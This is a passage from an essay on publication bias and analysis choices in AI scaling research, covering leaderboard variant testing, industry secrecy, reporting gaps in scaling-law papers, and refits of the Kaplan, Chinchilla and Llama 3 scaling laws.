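Real variants also differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. In the researchers' main simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for ten variants. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, they estimate a gain of 17.7 points if the variants are identical and about 56 if their true scores have a standard deviation of 20. Their approximation overestimates both gains, which are about 14 and 47 when calculated exactly.

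They also tested the idea on the live site. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators, who publish as Arena, rejected much of this. They said the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. They said the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because the copies' margins of error overlap. They also said that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs test more because they build more. Still, they promised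 that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

The operators have the better case on whether the published score is accurate. If a company tests 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points, about 43 points of the 47-point gain are real, because the company has found a variant that is better at winning votes, and only about 4 are luck. The operators' estimate of 11 points for identical models is also close to the exact figure of 14. Their reply that the margins of error overlap is weaker, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from ordinary noise.

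But the leaderboard is also used to compare companies, and the criticism holds for that use. A company with 27 attempts can outrank a company that builds better models on average but submits only one. In an earlier reply, the operators had stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this misses the main problem, which is that a company can choose which model to release based on its score while the other scores stay hidden.

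Singh and colleagues counted the private variants but never saw their scores. Nobody outside Meta and the site knows how much Meta gained from its 27 attempts, and the 50-point figure is not an estimate of that gain.

### How much of this applies to scaling research

Of the factors in these cases, the commercial incentive applies most easily to AI scaling research. Antidepressant makers had drugs to sell, and Meta had a product to launch. A company raising money on the promise that larger models will be better has at least as much reason to prefer a clean scaling curve.

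Turner and colleagues could count failed trials because the companies had to file them to get approval. A company can sell a model without listing the training runs that preceded it, so no similar register of failed runs exists. The method that Singh and colleagues used does not help either, because the private variants they studied were running on a public website, where anyone could ask them questions. A failed training run normally stays inside the company.

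Outcome switching is also possible in scaling research. The 11 misreported antidepressant trials were detectable only because the FDA had the original plans on file. A company that measures loss, several benchmark scores and a few versions of model size can likewise choose which to report after seeing the results, and outsiders have no earlier plan to compare with the paper. A forecast the company published before training would partly serve as such a plan.

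The 32 percent inflation found in antidepressant trials does not carry over to scaling research, and applying it to a published loss would be a mistake. Selective publication exaggerates results by favoring those that came out well by chance. Chance had a large effect in the trials, where a drug that worked was about as likely to fail as to pass, but it affects loss far less. Exam scores plotted against compute are noisier and therefore more comparable to the trials. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so publishing only the best of ten equally good models could add as much as 8 points to the score.

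The part of the best-of-N gain that comes from real differences also applies to training. Suppose a lab tries 50 recipes on small models and builds its ladder with the best one. The resulting curve can accurately describe that recipe, and it is the right curve for predicting how good the lab's models will be. Estimating how often a new recipe keeps working at larger scale also requires results from the other 49.

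Other labs can also test a scaling claim in a way they can't test a leaderboard rank. A rank depends on who voted and which rivals were on the site that month, but a scaling law is a claim about what happens when anyone trains models in a certain way. If a paper describes its recipe, another lab can train its own ladder and compare the exponents, at least for the smaller sizes. For example, two years after Kaplan and colleagues published their advice on dividing compute between model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own ladder and reached a different answer.

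Replication is a weaker safeguard against selective disclosure for the largest training runs, where the stakes are highest. Few organisations can afford to repeat these runs, and those that can are competitors with their own reasons not to publish what they find. Companies also tend to withhold the details a rival would need. Even a successful replication shows only that the published recipe scales, not how many others were abandoned.

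## What the published AI literature reports and leaves out

Since 2023, the largest American AI companies have published much less of the information a lab would need to repeat their scaling results. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the training compute, the hardware and the contents of the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report did include a plot showing that the forecast of GPT-4's loss was accurate, but the plot gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers couldn't tell how much compute any run had used.

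### Secrecy and selection in companies' publication rules

Most of the omissions from the GPT-4 report reflect secrecy rather than selective reporting of good results. Details of the model's size and data would have been useful to rivals whether the run went well or badly, so OpenAI had the same reason to withhold them either way. The forecast plot is harder to classify because OpenAI did not have to publish it, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have published an inaccurate forecast.

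By early 2024, top AI firms were asking staff to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Secrecy rules like these mostly hide good results. Over the previous decade, big technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also made publishing harder by imposing a six-month wait on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit and findings that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. The six-month wait applies regardless of a paper's findings, so it delays the published record without biasing it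 much. Withholding exploitable innovations hides good results, while withholding unflattering comparisons is selective disclosure in the strict sense, because the same comparisons would presumably have passed review if Gemini had performed better.

That is the most direct evidence of selective disclosure at a leading AI company, but it is limited. It comes from anonymous staff and concerns comparisons between finished models, not scaling runs. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

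Outsiders can rarely see a company decide which results to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook has presumably tried many measures against hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published research by the company on one that failed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the bans were Facebook's first attempt or the first that worked, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the latter more likely. Their examples are mostly about the harms of social media, where a company has more to fear from bad news than it does from a scaling curve that departs from the expected trend. But readers of a published series of training runs at increasing scale also cannot tell whether earlier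 attempts failed and went unreported.

A company can try out study designs in private before it announces one. This weakens one of the safeguards against outcome switching, which is to publish a forecast before training. A lab that has already trained many series of small models of increasing size can announce a forecast it already expects to be right.

### How rarely AI companies publish

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who wrote the 2005 paper on false research findings, and his colleagues posted a preprint about AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They identified 317 that had existed between 1998 and 2025, then searched for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. Celina Zhao covered the preprint for *Science*, in an article that Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces at length.

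There were 2,077 qualifying papers, and more than half of the companies had none. The top 5 percent of companies received over 90 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had written five or more of these papers.

These counts are evidence of secrecy or a lack of interest in publishing, but not of selection, because a company that publishes nothing, whatever it finds, leaves no biased sample. The definition excludes listed companies such as Google and Meta, which publish heavily, and probably includes many firms that build products on other companies' models and have no scaling research to disclose. The team also did not count blog posts or technical reports, although Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Zhao that many companies now announce their work that way. OpenAI, for example,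 published its loss figures of late 2026 in a post on its website.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, gave Zhao an economic explanation. Drug companies can protect a published discovery with patents, while AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. The standard example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anyone pays Google to use it. This fits the case in Jansen's model where competitors can copy nearly the whole gain, so the innovating firm keeps a good result to itself.

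Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the industry withholding key information. A few companies' choices about what to publish matter a great deal because other researchers rely on their work. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the major US universities it tracked. If scaling research is similarly concentrated, a few companies' internal review committees determine much of what others read about scaling.

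### What scaling papers omit

When researchers do publish a scaling study, they often leave out what a reader would need to check it. Li and colleagues recorded which details each of the 51 papers in their survey provided.

| Detail provided | Papers | Share of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified scaling law | 45 | 88% |
| Description of the training setup | 40 | 78% |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 | 71% |
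| Description of the evaluation | 29 | 57% |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 | 55% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 37% |
| Scores or checkpoints (saved copies of the models) | 17 | 33% |

A formula appears in 45 papers, but only 17 come with the measurements or models a reader would need to refit it. In 15 papers, the researchers did not explain how they counted compute or parameters. That choice can change the result, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they left out the embedding parameters.

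The survey also shows that most published ladders use small models. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved a model above 2 billion parameters, and in most of the 51, every model was below 1 billion. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Most models in this literature are hundreds of times smaller, and at those sizes a power law with a floor can look nearly the same as one without.

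Most of these gaps are probably carelessness, since leaving out the name of the curve-fitting algorithm doesn't make a result look any better. Removing data points is closer to selection. Several teams dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints or outliers before fitting, and said so. That can be legitimate, but the choice of which models to include has large effects. Li and colleagues trained models from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and when they left the largest ones out of the fit, the law's estimate of the best balance between data and model size shifted a great deal. Without code or scores, readers cannot check how a discarded point would have changed the curve.

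Of the 51 teams that Li and colleagues surveyed, a majority did not report validating their scaling law in any meaningful way. Most of those that did trained a model a few orders of magnitude larger than those used to fit the law and checked whether its result matched the prediction. This is a good test, but a researcher whose large model misses the prediction has an obvious reason to retrain it or change the formula, and the survey could cover only the tests that researchers reported.

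A researcher can fit a good law to a disappointing trend, so 45 out of 51 isn't a success rate comparable to the 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers whose first hypothesis held up.

### A publication-bias check on model design

Li and colleagues did not estimate how far publication bias distorts scaling results. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) made a partial attempt for the related question of how much design choices matter after accounting for scale. They compared the standard test scores of 92 openly available base models, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They were concerned that developers tend to release a model when it does well, so a design could look good partly because its failures were never released.

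Their check borrows a method from medical and economic meta-analysis:

1. Take one design choice, such as rotary position embeddings, a way of giving the model information about word order. On one test, compare the models that use it with those that don't, after adjusting for model size and training tokens. This gives an estimated effect and its standard error.
2. Do the same on each test that uses accuracy as its score. That gives about six estimates for each design choice.
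3. Fit a line that relates the estimates to their standard errors:

$$\text{effect}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{SE}_i$$

4. Use $\beta_0$ as the corrected effect. It is what the line predicts for an estimate with no error at all.

If noisy estimates get attention only when they are large, the noisier ones will show bigger effects and $\beta_1$ will be positive. Suppose an estimate with a standard error of 1 point shows an effect of 2 points, and one with a standard error of 3 shows an effect of 4. Extending the line through them to a standard error of zero gives a corrected effect of 1 point. A variant uses the squared standard error instead, and Liu and colleagues used one version or the other for each design choice.

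The corrected effects were small. Rotary embeddings added 1.5 percentage points of accuracy (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 2.2). RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the numbers inside a model, added 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.8), and grouped-query attention, which saves memory, added 3.4 (0.6 to 6.3). Some other estimates were too uncertain to use, such as the 5.4 points for learned position embeddings (−7.2 to 17.9). Liu and colleagues concluded that their main finding still held, that design choices of this sort matter modestly and that data and scale matter more.

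The check is weak because it rests on about six points per design choice. Those points come from different tests, so they can differ for reasons unrelated to publication, as with funnel plots of scaling exponents. Liu and colleagues also calculated the effects themselves for every test, so no developer could hide an unfavorable estimate. The relevant selection happened earlier, when developers decided which models to train and release.

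Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some designs that performed especially badly or well may never have reached the public, and write that "these are inherently unobservable and we cannot comment on them". A correction based on standard errors cannot account for these missing designs. Suppose developers try 40 versions of a design, with true effects spread evenly between −5 and +5 points, and release only the versions that help. The released versions average 2.5 points, while all 40 average zero. If the tests are long enough to measure the effects almost exactly, the standard errors are close to zero, so the correction changes almost nothing and the corrected effect is still about 2.5.

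### Machine learning for fluid equations

The evidence of selective reporting is better in a neighbouring subject, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article that compared the speed or computing requirements of the two approaches and found 82. The researchers claimed that machine learning did better in 76 of them (93 percent) and worse in four. The other two had similar or mixed results.

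McGreivy and Hakim had two rules for a fair comparison. Researchers must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any standard solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. They must also choose a standard solver that is efficient for the equation being solved. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one of these rules. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one case, a neural network went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to ten times slower.

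Weak comparisons can arise without anyone hiding a result, so McGreivy and Hakim looked for hidden results separately. They took a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 80 percent of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers, but in only 8 percent of the sampled articles' abstracts. Only 12 percent of the sampled articles gave it anywhere.

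Some of the gap probably exists because people don't bother to repeat what their colleagues already know. But a newcomer reading those abstracts would not learn that the technique is slow. A separate sample showed a similar pattern. Of the 232 abstracts in it that mentioned positive or negative experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

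Much of this research comes from universities, so the pattern can arise without commercial secrecy. McGreivy and Hakim blame both good intentions and bad incentives, because researchers want machine learning to be useful, and journals and employers reward them for showing that it is. Staff at an AI company have similar motives, and the company adds its own.

The 79 percent figure doesn't transfer to scaling laws, because a curve fitted to one design involves no comparison that could be unfair. A closer parallel is a claim that a new design scales better than an old one when the researchers have tuned only the new one. Such claims depend heavily on tuning. Li and colleagues' fitted laws changed dramatically when they used a single learning rate for models of every size instead of finding the best rate for each.

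### Unfavorable results that companies published

Companies sometimes publish unfavourable results. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons, including one from a 2021 paper in which Google researchers claimed a speedup of 40 to 80 times. Against a stronger solver, the neural network was slightly slower. A later team that included several of the same Google researchers had already published that result, in one of the four articles that reported a loss, although McGreivy and Hakim criticise how that article presented performance.

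Some of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey contain disappointing results about scale. DeepMind researchers found that adding more experts to a routed language model, which sends each token through only part of the network, brings diminishing returns beyond a point. Google researchers showed that some model designs scale worse than others.

The best-known collection of unfavorable results came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest in 2022. Its organisers offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and 11 tasks won. In one task, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good idea given the odds, after seeing examples in which good bets had also paid off. Larger models were more likely to answer based on the outcome instead of the odds. Anthropic and DeepMind let the organisers test their unreleased models, which suggests that companies do not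 suppress every result that makes scale look bad.

Google researchers then tested the 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times more compute than the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered, and on the last it improved throughout. The smaller range of sizes had therefore made scaling look worse than it was on these tasks. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed the decline on the betting task.

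Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling formula like Kaplan and colleagues' to 13 sets of test scores and reported every result. Model size and training tokens explained 85 percent of the variation in scores on a set of school mathematics problems, but only 29 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company with the same results could have published only the five best fits, all at 80 percent or above, without misstating any number.

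More recent industry papers also report failures. The Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 has a section on unsuccessful attempts. One was a search method, inspired by Go-playing programs, that ran into difficulties when the team scaled up training. Later that year, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, examined the stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error, and reported that performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by a team that included Anthropic researchers, describes tasks on which models, including Anthropic's own, became less accurate the longer they reasoned.

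These papers show that companies disclose some failures, but the ones they report do fairly little harm to admit. DeepSeek described its dead ends while announcing a model that worked. The Anthropic paper concerns compute used to answer questions, not to train models, and the Meta team presented its curve as a tool for predicting larger runs. None of the papers reports that loss had stopped falling as expected in a company's main series of increasingly large pretraining runs. We would expect this gap if companies hid such results, but also if no company had ever had one.

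### Why a survey cannot count the missing studies

A survey of published papers cannot separate those two possibilities, because it doesn't show how many studies were carried out. In the 82 articles on fluid equations, researchers claimed a win for machine learning in 76 and did not in six. If machine learning beat the solvers they chose 93 percent of the time, those articles could be every study carried out, but if it won only half the time, about 70 losing studies are missing. McGreivy and Hakim could go further only because they found a group of studies where the unfavorable answer was known beforehand and checked whether researchers had reported it.

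Nobody has yet assembled such a group for scaling research. Without one, the surveys can show that researchers report scaling results incompletely and that many of the results would be hard to reproduce, but not how many failed ladders are missing from the literature.

A survey also reveals little about the most important company papers, because few published scaling ladders include large models. Papers released with scores or checkpoints allow a stronger check, because an outsider can refit the curve and see whether the data support the published law.

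## Refitting published scaling data

Outsiders have refitted several of the best-known scaling curves, sometimes by reading the data points off a published figure. If a refit disagrees with the original, the company may have left out runs that spoiled its curve, which is selection, or it may have made a mistake. It may also have made one of several reasonable choices that lead to different curves, which Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths. A refit can only test the runs that the company plotted.

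### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The field's best-known disagreement is about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to train very large models on relatively little text and to stop well before the loss levels off. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent at about 0.5, so with ten times the compute, the model and dataset should each grow by a factor of 3.2.

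OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models followed the earlier advice. To test their own, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters.

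DeepMind publicly overturned another company's scaling law, and in doing so showed that its own previous flagship model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. DeepMind therefore did not hide every unflattering result, but it also had reasons to publish this one, since it was correcting a rival and had a better model to announce.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by not matching the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started from a close copy of the Kaplan setup and corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two text datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

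| Setup | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Instead of that schedule, tune batch size and optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

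The starting values are close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues got before a correction for batch size brought their estimate down to 0.73.

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the final layer, which turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. This omission understates compute by about 10 percent for the largest of Porian and colleagues' models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets the best run ended during warm-up or soon after, so the small models were poorly trained.

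The cause Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected moved the exponent by only about 0.03. Porian and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by choosing the batch size (how much text the model sees between updates) and the optimiser's settings separately for each model size, without ever decaying the learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right about how to allocate compute but mostly wrong about why the other team had disagreed. However, Porian and colleagues used much smaller runs than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and tuned their settings only on the smaller models.

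Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found part of the explanation using only information from the two papers. They used the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to simulate 20 models of the sizes in Kaplan and colleagues' study, from about 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and left the embedding parameters out of the count. This gave a size exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla constants they used. The omission matters only for small models, because the embedding table holds half the parameters in a model with about 20 million but a negligible share in a model with billions. As a check, Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with every parameter counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

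None of these explanations involves an unreported training run. Kaplan and colleagues openly left out the embedding table to get cleaner curves. Porian and colleagues suggest that this choice may also have led to a mistake, the omission of the final layer's compute. The warm-up problem was visible in one of Kaplan and colleagues' published plots. The wrong advice therefore came from both discretionary analysis choices and errors, partly because of a preference for clean curves.

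The errors also nearly cancelled in the plot of loss against compute, where Porian and colleagues found that the original and corrected curves almost coincide. The long warm-up and poor tuning made the loss too high, while the missing layer made the compute look too low. A reader who checked only that plot would not have noticed that the paper's advice on allocating compute was badly wrong.

### Epoch AI's replication of Chinchilla

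The Chinchilla paper had its own problem, which took two years to come out. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their law in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula with a floor directly to all their runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat that fit at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. There was no table of the losses, so they worked from a scatter plot:

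1. They converted the plot from the paper's PDF into a format that lists the position and colour of every dot. The position gave the model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. This recovered 245 runs out of the more than 400 that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained.
2. They set aside five runs with very little text for their size, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of runs with similar compute. They also reported what happened when they kept these runs in.
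3. They fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs, with the same measure of error and the same grid of starting guesses.
4. They repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, to see how much the constants varied.

The refitted constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance could explain. This table gives the loss forecasts from each set.

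| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for model size, $a$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, $b$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Forecast loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Forecast loss with ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The published confidence interval was stranger still. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the size exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval roughly 50 times wider from the same kind of fit. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many. That comes to about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. (The unrounded ratio is nearer 46, which would make it about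 510,000.)

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the bad fit to Hoffmann and colleagues averaging the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity they were minimising so small that the fitting software stopped too early. This also explains the narrow interval, because in every resample the software stopped close to where it had started, so the estimates hardly varied. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors, confirmed this after Epoch published the first version of its analysis.

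The other cause was rounding. The paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but a comment in its source files has 0.2849. The formula raises the number of tokens to that power, so at 100 billion tokens the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent. Rounding is also why the printed constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.937 and the unrounded ones give 1.921.

The faulty fit was clearly an error, and it is hard to see how it was convenient for DeepMind. It recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, when DeepMind had just trained Chinchilla on 20 and was presenting it as well proportioned. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit supports 20, in line with the other two methods in the paper. The error did make further scaling look too promising, because the estimated loss floor was too low and the predicted loss for a model ten times larger was too low by about 0.08. So a reader can't infer a motive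 just because a mistake makes scaling look better.

Epoch was missing more than 150 of the runs, and its comparison assumed that the ones it had were a representative sample. This assumption matters less now that Borgeaud has confirmed the cause of the discrepancy, which is unrelated to which runs were in the figure.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed another possible objection, that Epoch had introduced noise when it read the plot. Vector graphics store the coordinates of every point as numbers, which their software reads directly, to about three to four significant figures once it has worked out the axes. They decoded 115 runs from a different Chinchilla figure and refitted the formula. Their interval for the size exponent was about 0.045 wide, compared with the reported 0.001. It was centred on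 about 0.50, which leaves the Chinchilla paper's main finding intact.

Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval with a common and innocent shortcut, starting each resample's fit from the finished fit instead of from scratch. Borgeaud's explanation differs slightly, but in both accounts the fitting software barely moves from its starting point.

The method also lets readers recover the data plotted in a company's vector figure, whether or not the company meant to release it. This would not help much with the GPT-4 report's plot, which has no absolute compute scale.

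The main Chinchilla result also holds up despite discrepancies in the reported parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the number of parameters in each of 50 listed models from the Chinchilla paper's description of their designs. The standard formula's counts differed from the reported ones for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and up to 15.2 percent. They refitted the scaling law with three different counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio was, if anything, more constant across compute budgets with the standard count than with the reported one.

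Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to test the result. Multiplying every count by a constant barely changed the exponents, though it moved the best ratio. Adding a constant to every count affected the result more, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones, and the best ratio then drifted as budgets grew. Leaving out the embedding parameters has much the same effect, which fits what Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song found about the earlier law.

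### Bias in a popular fitting method

Another of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods has become more popular than the direct fit, and Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used it. A researcher picks a compute budget and trains several models, each using the full budget, from small models trained on a lot of text to large ones trained on little. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses form a U, called an IsoFLOP curve because every run on it uses the same number of operations. The researcher fits a parabola to the U and takes the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. The researcher repeats this at several budgets, then draws a straight line through the lowest points and extends it to estimate the best size at other budgets.

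*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on noise-free synthetic data with a known right answer. The method still got it wrong, because the U is not really a parabola. When the exponents for model size and data differ, one arm of the U is steeper than the other, which shifts the lowest point of the fitted parabola away from the true one. The shift grows when the models cover a wider range of sizes. With the published Chinchilla constants, and sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, the method recommended 5 percent too few tokens for a run 1,000 times larger than any in the ladder. When one exponent was three times the other, it recommended 23 percent too few.

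The method also goes wrong when the researcher misjudges where the bottom of the U is and puts most of the models on one side of it. If the guesses get worse as budgets grow, the slope of the final line is also wrong, and the error grows as the line is extended. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model.

They estimated the cost for Llama 3 from runs they read off Meta's figure. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's reported data exponent of 0.537. For the largest Llama 3 model, it gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit to the same runs did. Training on that many tokens would waste about 6.5 percent of the compute, worth some $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. These figures assume that the direct fit is correct, but direct fits can also be wrong,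 as Epoch found with Chinchilla.

I would class this as error, and Czech and colleagues say they are not criticising the original studies. A company that misjudges its own allocation wastes compute, so it has no reason to prefer the biased answer. But the remedy Czech and colleagues used shows how much the choice of runs can change the result. When they dropped the runs at budgets where the U was off-centre or too flat, nearly all of the discrepancy for Llama 3 disappeared. They stated their rules and showed the effect of each one, but a company could do the same filtering without disclosing it.

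### Equally good fits that disagree

These refits all compare one curve with another. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked whether the data determine a single curve. Frei works at Google DeepMind, where Mlodozeniec, of the University of Cambridge, did the work as a student researcher.

They used four ladders from the literature. Two were digitised from company papers, with 123 runs from Chinchilla and 133 from Llama 3. The others were 149 runs from a study of models with up to 17 billion parameters and 81 from an open project called Delphi. For each ladder they fitted the formula with a floor by the standard procedure, which runs the fitting software from a grid of starting guesses and keeps the best fit. They then searched for other sets of constants that fitted the data at least as well, and picked the two with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the compute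 of the largest run.

Depending on the ladder, reaching the same loss took between 14 and 146 times as much compute on the pessimistic curve as on the optimistic one. By the standard measure of fit, the published data give no reason to prefer either curve.

Such large differences in compute come from fairly small differences in loss. With the exponent of 0.15 that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, reducing the gap between the loss and its floor by a tenth takes about twice the compute. A forecast of the loss can therefore be close to correct, as OpenAI's was for GPT-4, while the same data leave the compute needed to reach a given loss very uncertain.

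Better fitting would remove some of the ambiguity. The standard fits were between 2 and 180 percent worse than the best possible, and the worse a fit is, the more other curves match the data at least as well. Finer grids of starting guesses generally narrowed the range. But some of the ambiguity comes from the data. In an invented example with ten data points and a formula with only three constants, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were both within 1 percent of the best possible. The two fits still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous, and they didn't have enough computing power to do the same proof for the five-constant formula. On the real ladders, their search was not guaranteed to find the most extreme curves, so the true ranges could be wider than 14 to 146 but not narrower.

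This is freedom in the analysis, and it means that a company could publish a favourable forecast without hiding any run:

1. It trains its ladder and plots every run.
2. It fits the standard formula several times, with different grids of starting guesses or different software settings. Each fit passes close to every point.
3. It publishes the fit whose curve is lowest at the scale of its next model.

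The company could defend its settings as ordinary. On the Llama 3 ladder, a coarse grid of 32 starting guesses gave a better fit than a grid of 3,125, so the rule that more guesses are better does not settle which result to report. In Rosenthal's terms, a forecast like this one has a fail-safe number of zero, meaning that no unpublished null results are needed to overturn it.

None of the refits shows that a company has chosen an optimistic fit from a set of equally good ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty fit was optimistic, but it came from fitting software that stopped too soon, not from such a choice. Outsiders need the data points, not just the fitted curve, to repeat Mlodozeniec and Frei's search and see how widely equally good fits vary.

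Data from runs larger than those in the fit would also narrow the range. The Delphi project left seven larger runs out of its fit to check its extrapolation, with up to about 275 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. A company that has trained its next model but publishes only its older scaling runs and a forecast is withholding the same kind of check.

### Scores on tests

Loss is easier to extrapolate than the capabilities companies mostly use to sell models, because loss is only loosely related to performance on a particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined each of the 46 tests in an earlier study that had reported smooth relations between loss and performance. On 18 of them (39 percent), scores improved smoothly as loss fell, following a simple curve closely enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores got worse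 with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

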